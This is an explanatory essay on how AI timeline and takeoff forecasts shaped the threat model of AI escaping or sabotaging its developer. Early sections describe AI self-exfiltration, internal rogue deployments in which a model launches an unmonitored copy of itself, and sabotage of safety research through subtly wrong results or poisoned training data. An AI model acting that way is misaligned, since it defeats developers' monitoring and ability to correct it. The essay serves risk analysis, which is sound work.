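# How forecasts of short timelines and gradual AI progress shaped the fear of AI escaping or sabotaging its developers

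## What does it mean for an AI to escape its own developer, and what do forecasts have to do with it?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also use those systems to build the next ones. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Each agent is a running copy of a trained model that works through a task by itself, writing code, starting experiments and reading the results. Anthropic says it screens every action before the agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, which comes to more than 20,000 blocked actions. Many were presumably mistakes, but the count alone doesn't show whether any were attempts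 at something worse. Suppose a few of the agents are pursuing something the company does not want, and one of them gets an action past the screen.

Many AI safety researchers now start from the lab-escape threat model, in which harm begins when an AI escapes its developer's control from inside the developer's own systems ("lab" is the field's usual word for an AI company). The AI in these accounts is about as able as a good engineer or scientist. Earlier writing on AI risk often described a machine that far surpasses human ability before anyone has had time to put it to work. Over the same period, forecasts changed about when powerful AI would arrive and how long it would take to grow from useful to overwhelming. One explanation for the shift in attention is that these changes in forecasts caused it.

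### What counts as escape

The most familiar form of escape is self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. The weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and they are in effect the model. Whoever runs the copy can retrain it to remove its safety training, and the developer cannot shut it down.

A copy of a model can also escape its developer's control while still running on the developer's machines. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a 2024 essay from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems one does not trust, defines a rogue deployment as a running copy of a model to which the developer's safety measures do not apply. It is internal if the copy runs on the developer's own machines and external if it runs elsewhere. For example, a company might have a weaker model that it trusts read the transcript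 whenever its strongest model works, looking for signs of plotting or hacking. An internal rogue deployment could begin when the strong model, while doing AI development on a machine that holds its own weights, writes a script that loads those weights and starts a second copy, whose transcript nobody reads. Redwood Research puts the length of such a script at about twenty lines of Python. The copy may have very little computing power, such as a slice of a training job for which somebody approved 100 hours of chip time, or it may control most of a datacentre.

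Each kind is hard to defend against in its own way. Weights are large files, so a company might catch most attempts to smuggle them out by capping how much data leaves the datacentre. No such cap exists for a copy that stays inside, but the company knows where its datacentre is and can, at great expense, turn the whole thing off. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the essay, said in a later comment that internal rogue deployments are probably the more important kind to think about when a company uses agents in-house that may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend.

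METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, defines a rogue deployment slightly differently from Redwood Research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines it as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". An employee who runs a model without its monitor out of laziness has created a rogue deployment in Redwood Research's sense, because the safety measures are missing, but hardly in METR's, because a human knows about it. The difference does not matter for most cases that worry people. METR concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR had access to the companies' best internal models and their raw reasoning, so its assessment is better evidence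 than an outsider's guess. But the companies could redact what they had shared or leave the exercise without anyone hearing of it, and METR says it held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the risk.

In research sabotage, an AI deliberately spoils the work its developer gives it, especially work on the safety of later systems. Unlike in the other two cases, nothing runs where it should not. Asked to check whether a successor is safe, the AI might hand in subtly wrong results so that the company trusts a model it shouldn't. Or it might slip poisoned examples into the successor's training data. Redwood Research classifies sabotaged safety research as a catastrophe *without* a rogue deployment, meaning that every safety measure was running throughout and none detected the problem. "Escape" is a loose term for this, but sabotage belongs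 with the other two cases because all three involve an AI inside the lab misusing access it has for its work.

None of these events is itself a "catastrophe", a word Redwood Research keeps for end results such as an AI amassing power or starting a war. A stolen copy that sits idle on a rented server, for example, has not yet hurt anyone. Researchers who expect an AI of moderate ability to begin with escape or sabotage do so because starting an unmonitored copy looks far easier than doing enormous harm while being monitored.

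Governments tend to use a broader phrase, "loss of control", but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus on what it covers. Some authors tie it to AI that surpasses human intelligence, or explicitly to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Definitions also differ on whether control can be regained. The International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining it, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves recovery open. An internal rogue copy that the company finds and deletes the next day could therefore count as loss of control under the European wording but not under the report's. The disagreement about capability matters more here, because there is stronger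 reason to examine the agents in today's datacentres closely if loss of control can begin with a system as able as a good engineer than if it requires superintelligence.

### When it arrives, and how long the passage takes

So it matters how long AI stays at about the level of a good engineer. The vocabulary for this is muddled, so it helps to define a few terms.

Roughly human-level AI can do much or all of a skilled researcher's work without being vastly better than the best humans. Superintelligence is vastly better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The human-level period is the calendar time during which the most capable AI in existence is roughly human-level. The lower boundary of human-level is blurry, and the systems of 2026 are somewhere near it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper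 and has to reproduce the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time fifteen months later. But reproducing research is easier than coming up with an idea worth testing. CNA reported that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 and did none of it fully autonomously. Reasonable people will disagree about whether that is "much" of a researcher's work.

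A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. *Takeoff* is the transition from AI that has large effects on the world to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is measured by the calendar time between two stated milestones. A takeoff is *continuous* if it has no large jumps, so that slightly weaker systems exist before each stronger one.

Short timelines and gradual progress can easily occur separately, as two invented curves show. Both curves use a score on which 100 marks the first roughly human-level AI and 1,000 marks superintelligence. The best system's score grows by half every year on curve A and by half every two months on curve B.

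| Score of the best AI | Date on curve A | Date on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| 150 | January 2029 | March 2028 |
| 225 | January 2030 | May 2028 |
| 338 | January 2031 | July 2028 |
| 506 | January 2032 | September 2028 |
| 759 | January 2033 | November 2028 |
| 1,139 | January 2034 | January 2029 |

Both curves show the same systems in the same order, each 50% better than the last, so both takeoffs are continuous. But going from 100 to 1,000 takes nearly six years on curve A and less than one on curve B. Safety researchers would have a year to study the 506 system before the 759 system existed on curve A, and two months on curve B. The timeline to human-level AI is equally short on both. If every date were thirty years later, the timelines would be long, but the takeoffs would last just as long as before. Even a discontinuous jump doesn't determine the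 dates, since AI could stay at 100 for five years and then jump to 1,000 overnight.

People in the field have confused continuous progress with slow progress for years, largely because "slow takeoff" became the usual name for a continuous one. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, criticised the name in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. He had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Paul Christiano, the researcher who he thinks popularised the phrase, expected both smoother progress and later dates, which added to the confusion. Raemon's weak guess is that a smooth takeoff would on average be quicker, because AI that improves gradually starts to help with AI research early, and each improvement speeds up the next. AI that arrives in one late jump would have done little to speed up its own development. The blog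 Astral Codex Ten also argues that continuous change isn't necessarily gentle, comparing it to the face of Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

How smooth progress looks also depends on what one plots. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though observers can measure it only vaguely. When it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it rises from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate, society changes completely. The AI would take only about eight months to go from an IQ of 70 to 150, a range that includes nearly everyone alive. So a person can fully accept that progress is continuous and still expect the human-level period to end almost before anyone has organised a response.

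### From brief passage to expected setting

The older expectation was close to this. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to start the field of AI safety, debated the economist Robin Hanson. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, taking decades or more. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers began building human-like AIs, more computing power and the AIs' own contributions would soon lead to superintelligence, in anything from a few hours to a few years depending on the starting point. He has compared this to human evolution, in which apes grew cleverer for a very long time with modest results before one branch developed language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. The step from chimpanzee to human took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI research is about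 one year, though the blog itself calls this scaling forced. If Yudkowsky is right, there is little reason to plan for human-level AI as a separate stage, because it will not last long enough for an AI working at a lab to sabotage much. The theory of how to make AI safe also has to be finished in advance, without trial and error, because if it fails on the first system that can really test it, there may be no second attempt.

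The historical claim is that forecasts of gradual progress, models that tie AI's abilities to computing power, and shorter timelines together overturned this picture. On this account, they led people to expect the human-level period to last many years rather than pass quickly, and so to pay more attention to it. If AI systems about as able as their human colleagues are going to work inside labs for years, it makes sense to ask what they could do there, and there is time to test weaker systems first and see how they misbehave.

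Short timelines bring the human-level period closer but do not lengthen it, as curve B shows, and they may shorten it. With an earlier start, companies and their security would have less time to change from what they are now. The old range extended up to "a few years," which overlaps with some of the forecasts that replaced it.

Whether the human-level period would last "many years" is disputed. Christiano forecast how quickly the world economy would double, which bounds the length of that period only indirectly. Tom Davidson's compute-based model, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, had AI going from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years, and from there to superintelligence in one to twelve months. On that model the period is not obviously "many years", since it lasts three or four years if counted from the 20% milestone and at most a year if counted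 from when AI matches professionals at everything.

The newest evidence leans towards the shorter end but is not conclusive. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. At that point, AI systems would build better AI systems without needing people. Mowshowitz allows that the estimate could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the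 argument that most affects how long the human-level period would last.

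## How did forecasts come to include years of capable AI before superintelligence?

The main argument for expecting capable AI well before superintelligence starts from the fact that a mediocre version of a technology usually comes before a good one. Christiano (2018) applied this to AI in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay on his blog The Sideways View. He argued that somebody will probably build a slightly worse machine before an extremely intelligent one, because it is easier to work out how. If an extremely intelligent AI could remake the economy and win wars, one that fell slightly short could do nearly as much, so the world would already have changed radically by the time its successor arrived.

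Part of the argument is economic. Christiano reasoned that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on a less capable AI that could still transform the world, and collect six months of huge profits. He thought this pattern had held up well throughout the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

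Christiano also proposed a test, under which takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate of about 3%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for something much more gradual in his book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a group that looks for historical precedents for AI progress, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries and his moderate one takes months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on that scale. Christiano expected the gap between AI that raises growth to about 50% a year and AI that raises it to 100% to last years, rather than months or decades, but according to Astral Codex Ten, he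 still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The test measures the economy, so it only loosely limits how long the human-level period lasts. If narrow systems that drive lorries and write software doubled world output over four years, the takeoff would count as slow even if human-level AI then arrived and led to superintelligence a month later. Human-level AI could also exist for a decade without any four-year doubling, if laws and caution kept it out of most industries.

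When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in an online chat, Yudkowsky granted that a weaker system always comes first but denied that it has to come years earlier or do a comparable share of the work. He thought AI that improves itself could cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor. If each fission sets off an average of 0.999 further fissions, the reaction dies away, and at 1.001 it keeps growing, though the two reactors are almost identical. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, they had a reactor that could almost sustain one. Yudkowsky also expected bureaucracy to keep useful AI from showing up in economic statistics, with the economy growing about 5% a year until the day everybody dies. And he thought an AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would expect to get caught and so do nothing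 suspicious, which means the operators would never see a nearly successful attempt.

These examples show that a weaker predecessor can exist without giving anyone much warning, but not that the interval will be short. Christiano answered that one can estimate the interval by finding the point at which AI contributes about as much as people do, and asking how long it then takes to become twice as useful. He guessed around a year, rather than weeks. He described AI that doubles the speed of AI research as a whole, then takes perhaps six months to double it again, and then three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into a single year, so most of the gradual part would be over by the time AI had first doubled the speed of research.

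### Putting a length on the passage

Christiano gave a reason to expect years of capable AI before superintelligence, but he did not calculate how many. Davidson (2023) tried to do so in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks are those that people could in principle do remotely or with their brains, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that businesses could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made that a priority. "Automate" means that AI can do the task and that there is enough computing power to run the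 copies needed to replace everyone doing it. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* restates the starting point as 20% of jobs, which makes it sound more dramatic than it has to be. AI could reach 20% by doing a fifth of the work in every office without being able to take over a single job. Even so, by Davidson's reckoning, AI at the starting point could add around $10 trillion a year, because world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour.

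To turn a difference in ability into a length of time, he assumes that ability depends on effective compute, meaning the computing power that goes into training a model, adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For the largest training run in the world at a given moment,

*effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP*

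"Software" here means the efficiency of the training algorithms. If researchers find a way to produce the same model with half the computation, software has doubled, and effective compute doubles without any new chips. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. With invented figures, if in one year software doubles, a dollar buys 1.25 times as much computation, and the developer spends four times as much, effective compute grows tenfold, or by one order of magnitude.

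The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times more. In his central scenario, with 2020 algorithms, training the 20% system would take 10³² FLOP and training the 100% system would take 10³⁶. He bases the larger figure on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, which estimated the compute needed to train AI by comparison with biology.

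The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude is thin and conflicting. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 300 times as much training computation as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. An estimate based on brain size is about two. A brain 10% larger goes with roughly five extra IQ points, and if one extends that relation ("heroically", in his word), a brain ten times larger would be worth about 120 points. But this treats intelligence as one scale, and a computer may excel at some tasks long before it can do others at all. If easy tasks need training only on ten-second exercises but the hardest need training on month-long projects, the gap exceeds five. Davidson considered anything from one to eight plausible.

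### From eight years to three

The simplest calculation assumes no help from AI itself. Developers can cover about one of the four orders of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for their biggest training run. That share can only grow so far, so the other three have to come from better algorithms, cheaper computation and growth in the world's total spending on chips. Together these add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so three take about seven and a half years. Davidson rounds this to eight years for the whole gap, an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. When he adds further bottlenecks, but still no help from AI, the estimate rises to about 12 years.

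Davidson then adds the effect of AI doing AI research. If AI can do half of the tasks in a research programme, the people who did them can move to the other half, which doubles the number of people on each remaining task and doubles the output. Far more AI copies can also work on the automated half than people did before. The tasks that only humans can do limit how much this helps, but Davidson guesses that it could raise output by a further factor of up to four.

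If *a* is the share of tasks that AI has taken over, his formula puts the speedup between 1/(1 − *a*) and 1/(1 − *a*)³. Automating a fifth of the tasks speeds up the work by a factor of 1.25 to about 2. Automating half gives 2 to 8, and three quarters gives 4 to 64. Every time the human share halves, the speed at least doubles, so the acceleration is strongest towards the end. The acceleration is limited, because the full model also includes inputs that more thinking cannot replace, such as scarce chips for running experiments. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

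Automating AI research creates a feedback loop. A larger training run produces AI that can do more research tasks, which speeds up improvements in algorithms and chips, which makes the next training run larger. The economy also grows faster and can pay for more chips. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates how strong the loop would already be at the start of takeoff. His conservative guess is that AI would by then do 20% of the tasks in AI research and speed it up by a factor of 1.3. His somewhat aggressive guess is 40% of tasks and a factor of 1.8. He calls this a massive uncertainty. With best-guess inputs throughout, automation cuts the 12 years to about 5.

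Since nearly every input is a guess, Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. The median run takes about three years, and two things make it shorter than five years. If AGI is fairly easy to train, the gap can't be enormous, which lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. In many runs, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already doing a good deal of its own development when the measured period begins.

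The table gives the years from 20% to 100% automation, assuming full automation arrives by 2100. AI research here covers both software and hardware.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, tasks in the general economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulation, tasks in AI research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own estimate, general economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own estimate, AI research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

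The figures for AI research are longer because they count from when AI can do 20% of research tasks, which may happen before it can do 20% of the economy's tasks. These figures are more useful to anyone worried about what AI might do inside a lab. Davidson's own estimates differ from the simulation's because he used his judgment to adjust for what the model leaves out. He gave about ten percentage points more probability to a takeoff of under a year, mostly because progress might jump, and otherwise expected takeoff to last about 30% longer because of ordinary friction. The figure of "about three years" is within a range from a few months to two decades.

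In *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his study, Davidson restates Christiano's test as a ratio between successive doubling times of the world economy. Going straight from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling is a ratio of four. He calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. He estimates that the doubling that ended in 1820 took 223 years, the next took 83 and the one after that 33, so the ratios around the Industrial Revolution were between two and three. For AI, he expected a couple of ratios of three or four and then a run of ratios slightly below two, with a more than 20% chance of a ratio above eight at some point. His best guess is therefore close to the line between slow and fast, and somewhat more abrupt than the Industrial Revolution.

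### The three years end at human level

Davidson's three years cover the period before AGI, not how long AI would stay at human level. Davidson's best guess is that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, unless people deliberately slow down.

Davidson's main reason was the amount of labour that would suddenly become available. A developer with enough computing power to train AGI could use that power to run roughly ten trillion copies, according to his best-guess inputs. When he wrote, tens of thousands of people were working on the most advanced AI software. He didn't assume that all the copies would be useful, but even a tenfold increase in research labour would matter a lot, because human researchers alone were already doubling the efficiency of algorithms about once a year. He expected the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. He also thought it more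 likely than not that software progress would then keep accelerating without more chips until the total output of AI had grown by several orders of magnitude.

Davidson lists several things that could slow the step from AGI to superintelligence. Good ideas may have become much harder to find by then. Progress may have to wait for expensive experiments, or for training runs that take months no matter who designs them. And if AGI needs very little computation to train, developers may not have enough chips to run a large workforce of copies. He still expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, but he gives less support for this estimate than for his headline figure of three years, and says this step was not his main focus. Bostrom had used "takeoff" for this last step, so his figures and Davidson's headline figure cover different intervals.

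The median forecast time from AI that can do 20% of research tasks to superintelligence is about five years. The human-level period would be shorter, since AI that can do 20% of these tasks is not yet roughly human-level, while AI that can do 80% arguably is. "Many years" is possible on these forecasts, but only at the slow end of the range.

Software progress would also be much faster at the end of the period than at the start. Five years before full automation, the median software doubling time in Davidson's simulations is 2.4 years. Two years before, it is 1.2 years, and one year before, it is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If a safety team needed six months to study a model in that final year, its colleagues would have replaced the model well before the study was finished.

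The part of the interval useful for safety may be even shorter. An AI that could give clear evidence of danger probably arrives after the 20% mark, and one that could kill everyone if it had the wrong aims probably arrives before the 100% mark. Davidson stresses this point in his strongest case for a fast takeoff. Even if AI can provide such evidence, a company might not see it until later, which leaves less time to act.

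Much longer takeoffs require AGI to be very hard to build. If AI short of AGI can earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, investment will rise steeply and AI will speed up its own development. Somebody will then build AGI within about ten years, unless it is still much harder to build than the AI that already exists. In the companion post, Davidson reports that he struggled to make the model produce a takeoff of more than ten years unless AGI would have taken at least 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a hundred times his median estimate.

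In Davidson's simulation, an earlier date for full automation also goes with a faster takeoff. When Davidson ran it again with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. The median takeoff shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7 in the general economy, and from 4.3 to 3.7 in AI research. One cause is that the gap can't be larger than the remaining distance to AGI. Another is that developers would reach the 20% mark while their biggest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could cover much of the gap by using more chips. A forecast that moves full automation a decade earlier but keeps the three-year takeoff therefore mixes the results of two different runs.

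In the model, if the difficulty of AGI and everything else stay the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI *sooner*, because the 20% system becomes easier to build and starts helping with research earlier. In practice, something else might well change. For example, if the last tasks are hard because good training data for them is scarce, the same scarcity could make AI less useful for research. Takeoff would then be slow, and AGI would also arrive late.

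### How far to trust the numbers

The 20% starting point is arbitrary, as Davidson admits. He thought 5% was too low because one or two successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for it, and 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. Choosing a different starting point would lengthen or shorten takeoff without changing anything about the AI. There is also no straightforward way to measure what percentage of tasks AI can do, so people could argue for years about whether takeoff had begun. Davidson inferred from AI's small revenues that it could readily automate less than 1% of tasks when he wrote.

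A more serious worry is that the model assumes gradual progress. It assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that ability rises smoothly as effective compute grows. It can show that a smooth takeoff may be fast, but not that takeoff will be smooth, so it doesn't settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Davidson separately estimated a chance of about 6% that AI would make a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress somewhere around the human range of ability. He found the specific arguments for such jumps unconvincing.

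An unnamed expert reviewer of the draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, was less sure. The reviewer gave the example of chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A technique like that changes what kinds of problems the model can handle, and it is hard to describe as a way to get the same result with less computation. The reviewer would not have been shocked if another such technique had pushed AI "over the finish line" within a few years, and thought there was a good chance that takeoff would be much faster and sooner than Davidson forecast.

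The same reviewer also thought that, even if the smooth model was right, it might make takeoff too short by underestimating the gap. Davidson's published summary uses an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which cognitive work is a landscape, height stands for difficulty to a machine, and the water level rises as AI improves. The gap is the rise in water level between covering a fifth of the land and covering the highest peak. Evidence about how much computation takes a program from weak to strong play at Go measures the height of only one hill. Comparisons with brains and IQ have a similar weakness, since they rank every task by how hard it is for people. The reviewer argued that such evidence gives minimum values for the gap, so one should take the largest of them, but Davidson seemed to be averaging them. Language models already looked likely to master some written tests with about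 four orders of magnitude less computation than others, and the economy's tasks surely vary more than written tests do.

Another of the reviewer's objections implies faster progress. Davidson treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier, so one that is equivalent to having ten times as many chips today has the same benefit at any scale. But measurements of transformers, the design behind today's language models, suggest that their advantage over an older design grows with the size of the training run. The reviewer calculates that moving from training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP to runs of 10³⁶ would make a fixed multiplier too small by a factor of about 150. With three such advances, the factor would be several million, which is more than the entire gap in Davidson's best guess. Both figures depend on extending one comparison across twelve orders of magnitude, so they are at least as doubtful as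 Davidson's estimate.

Nobody had tested the model against history either. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 to see whether it could reproduce the following decade, and picking out early, surprising predictions to judge it by later. The reviewer compared the whole project to forecasting the effects of the industrial revolution from 1750, without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still thought the report was close to the best this method could produce. That seems fair. The objections don't all push the forecast in the same direction, so they widen its range much more than they move its middle.

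The model does not include data. AI systems need text, recordings and practice environments to learn from, as well as computation, and the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years as the other inputs were. Davidson says that including data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can get more. In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Trent Kannegieter argued that it would make takeoff slower and that the forecast dates should be later. Davidson replied that the review made many good points, and explained where he disagreed. Kannegieter then accepted that breakthroughs in synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training other AI systems, would ease his concern about quality. But he first wanted to see synthetic data in which each example is true to the real world and the whole collection contains the right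 mix of cases.

Coding is well suited to automation because a machine can sometimes check whether a program works. The draft's reviewer made this point, and added that AI research involves a lot of coding, has many benchmarks for measuring progress, and takes place in companies with strong incentives to automate it. If AI learns to do research early for these reasons, while automating other work requires better data, takeoff could be shorter than in Davidson's model.

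Davidson also takes seriously some historical evidence for a slower takeoff. Computers took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best in chess, Go and draughts. Anyone who forecasts that AI will pass through the human range on most valuable work in a few years has to explain why it would go faster. Davidson's possible explanations include faster growth in investment and help from AI itself, neither of which the game-playing programs had. Another may be that skill varies much less among people who are paid for it than between beginners and champions. He leaves the question open and calls it very important.

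The model also leaves out the delay between building an AI and putting it to use. Davidson expects this delay to be long in the wider economy. Even if AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in three years, he thinks the economy might take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of its tasks to using it for more than 95%, provided the AI is safe. Firms need time to reorganise, workers will resist being replaced, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. The reviewer objected that such delays can't be left out or represented by a smaller gap, because runaway growth requires each improvement to feed into the next ever more quickly, and a fixed delay anywhere in the loop prevents that.

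Davidson expects less delay in adopting AI in AI research than in any other part of the economy. A lab that uses a model internally has no customers to reassure and faces less regulation. It may even prefer using its best systems to develop their successors over selling them. In the companion post he therefore expects the use of AI in AI research to follow its abilities fairly closely. He also gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year, roughly 3% of world output, to the world economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. In that case, Christiano's four-year doubling would not have happened, and people outside the labs would have seen little of the years of capable AI because the AI would have spent much of that time at work inside the companies that built it.

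## What did shorter timelines add?

If AI transforms the world in three years, its developer will probably be a company that already exists, with many of the same staff. That company will train a large neural network by rewarding it for good results and keep the weights on networked machines in a datacentre. If the transformation doesn't come until 2070, nobody can say today who will build the AI. It might come from a government project using a method not yet invented, on hardware that doesn't store a model as a file.

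The lab-escape threat model depends on how a company stores its AI and what it lets the AI do. An AI can copy its own weights only if they are stored as a file on a machine it can reach, and it can start an unmonitored copy only if the company lets it run code with access to that file. If researchers expect advanced AI soon, they can take such details from existing companies and describe a failure step by step.

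In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, though it thought the model weights alone might be more secure.

### How the dates moved

For several years the best-known forecast was the "biological anchors" report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which Cotra wrote as a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She based the estimate on several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. She then estimated when better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make that much computation affordable. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, she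 divided 90% of her confidence among the estimates from these comparisons and gave 10% to the possibility that all of them were far too low.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner, but he gave few numbers of his own apart from a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

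Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She moved the date partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and partly because developers might be able to train such a system mostly on short tasks, which need less computation than tasks that take a long time to score. She had also loosened her definition of "transformative", which brings the date forward even without faster progress, so the ten-year shift overstates how much her view of the pace had changed. She also thought regulation and the need for massive investment could delay transformative AI.

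Her new figures imply almost four percentage points of probability a year from 2036 to 2040, then only one a year in the 2040s. On these numbers, someone who reached 2040 without transformative AI would give it just a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years. That looks low, which suggests that the exact shape of the forecast shouldn't be given much weight.

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with predicting the AI boom and recognizing that larger training runs would keep producing better systems. But it no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. It says the debate is now mostly over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come from people who expect today's methods to fail.

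Since then, forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project and wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was around 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had moved later, to the end of 2030. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then later again to 2035. Some of the early medians are reconstructions, such as Kokotajlo's for early 2020, which comes from a 40% chance he had given for 2040.

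In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the forecasts earlier again, shifting Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A leading AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group's preferred way of estimating that date, which it added in August, starts from coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. No help at all is an uplift of 1, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

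*time needed = 5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months*

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Nobody knows the present uplift well. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4. With the same doubling time, starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030 and starting at 4 gives autumn 2027, so even this large disagreement moves the forecast by less than three years. The forecast depends much more on the trend continuing at about its present rate.

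A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post questioned whether uplift is the right thing to extrapolate, since AI might make an engineer 20 times faster and still be useless without one. A reply argued that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair sign of how close AI is to doing all of it. The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that two other methods, based on company revenue and on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, gave similar dates. But it admitted that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed what it already believed.

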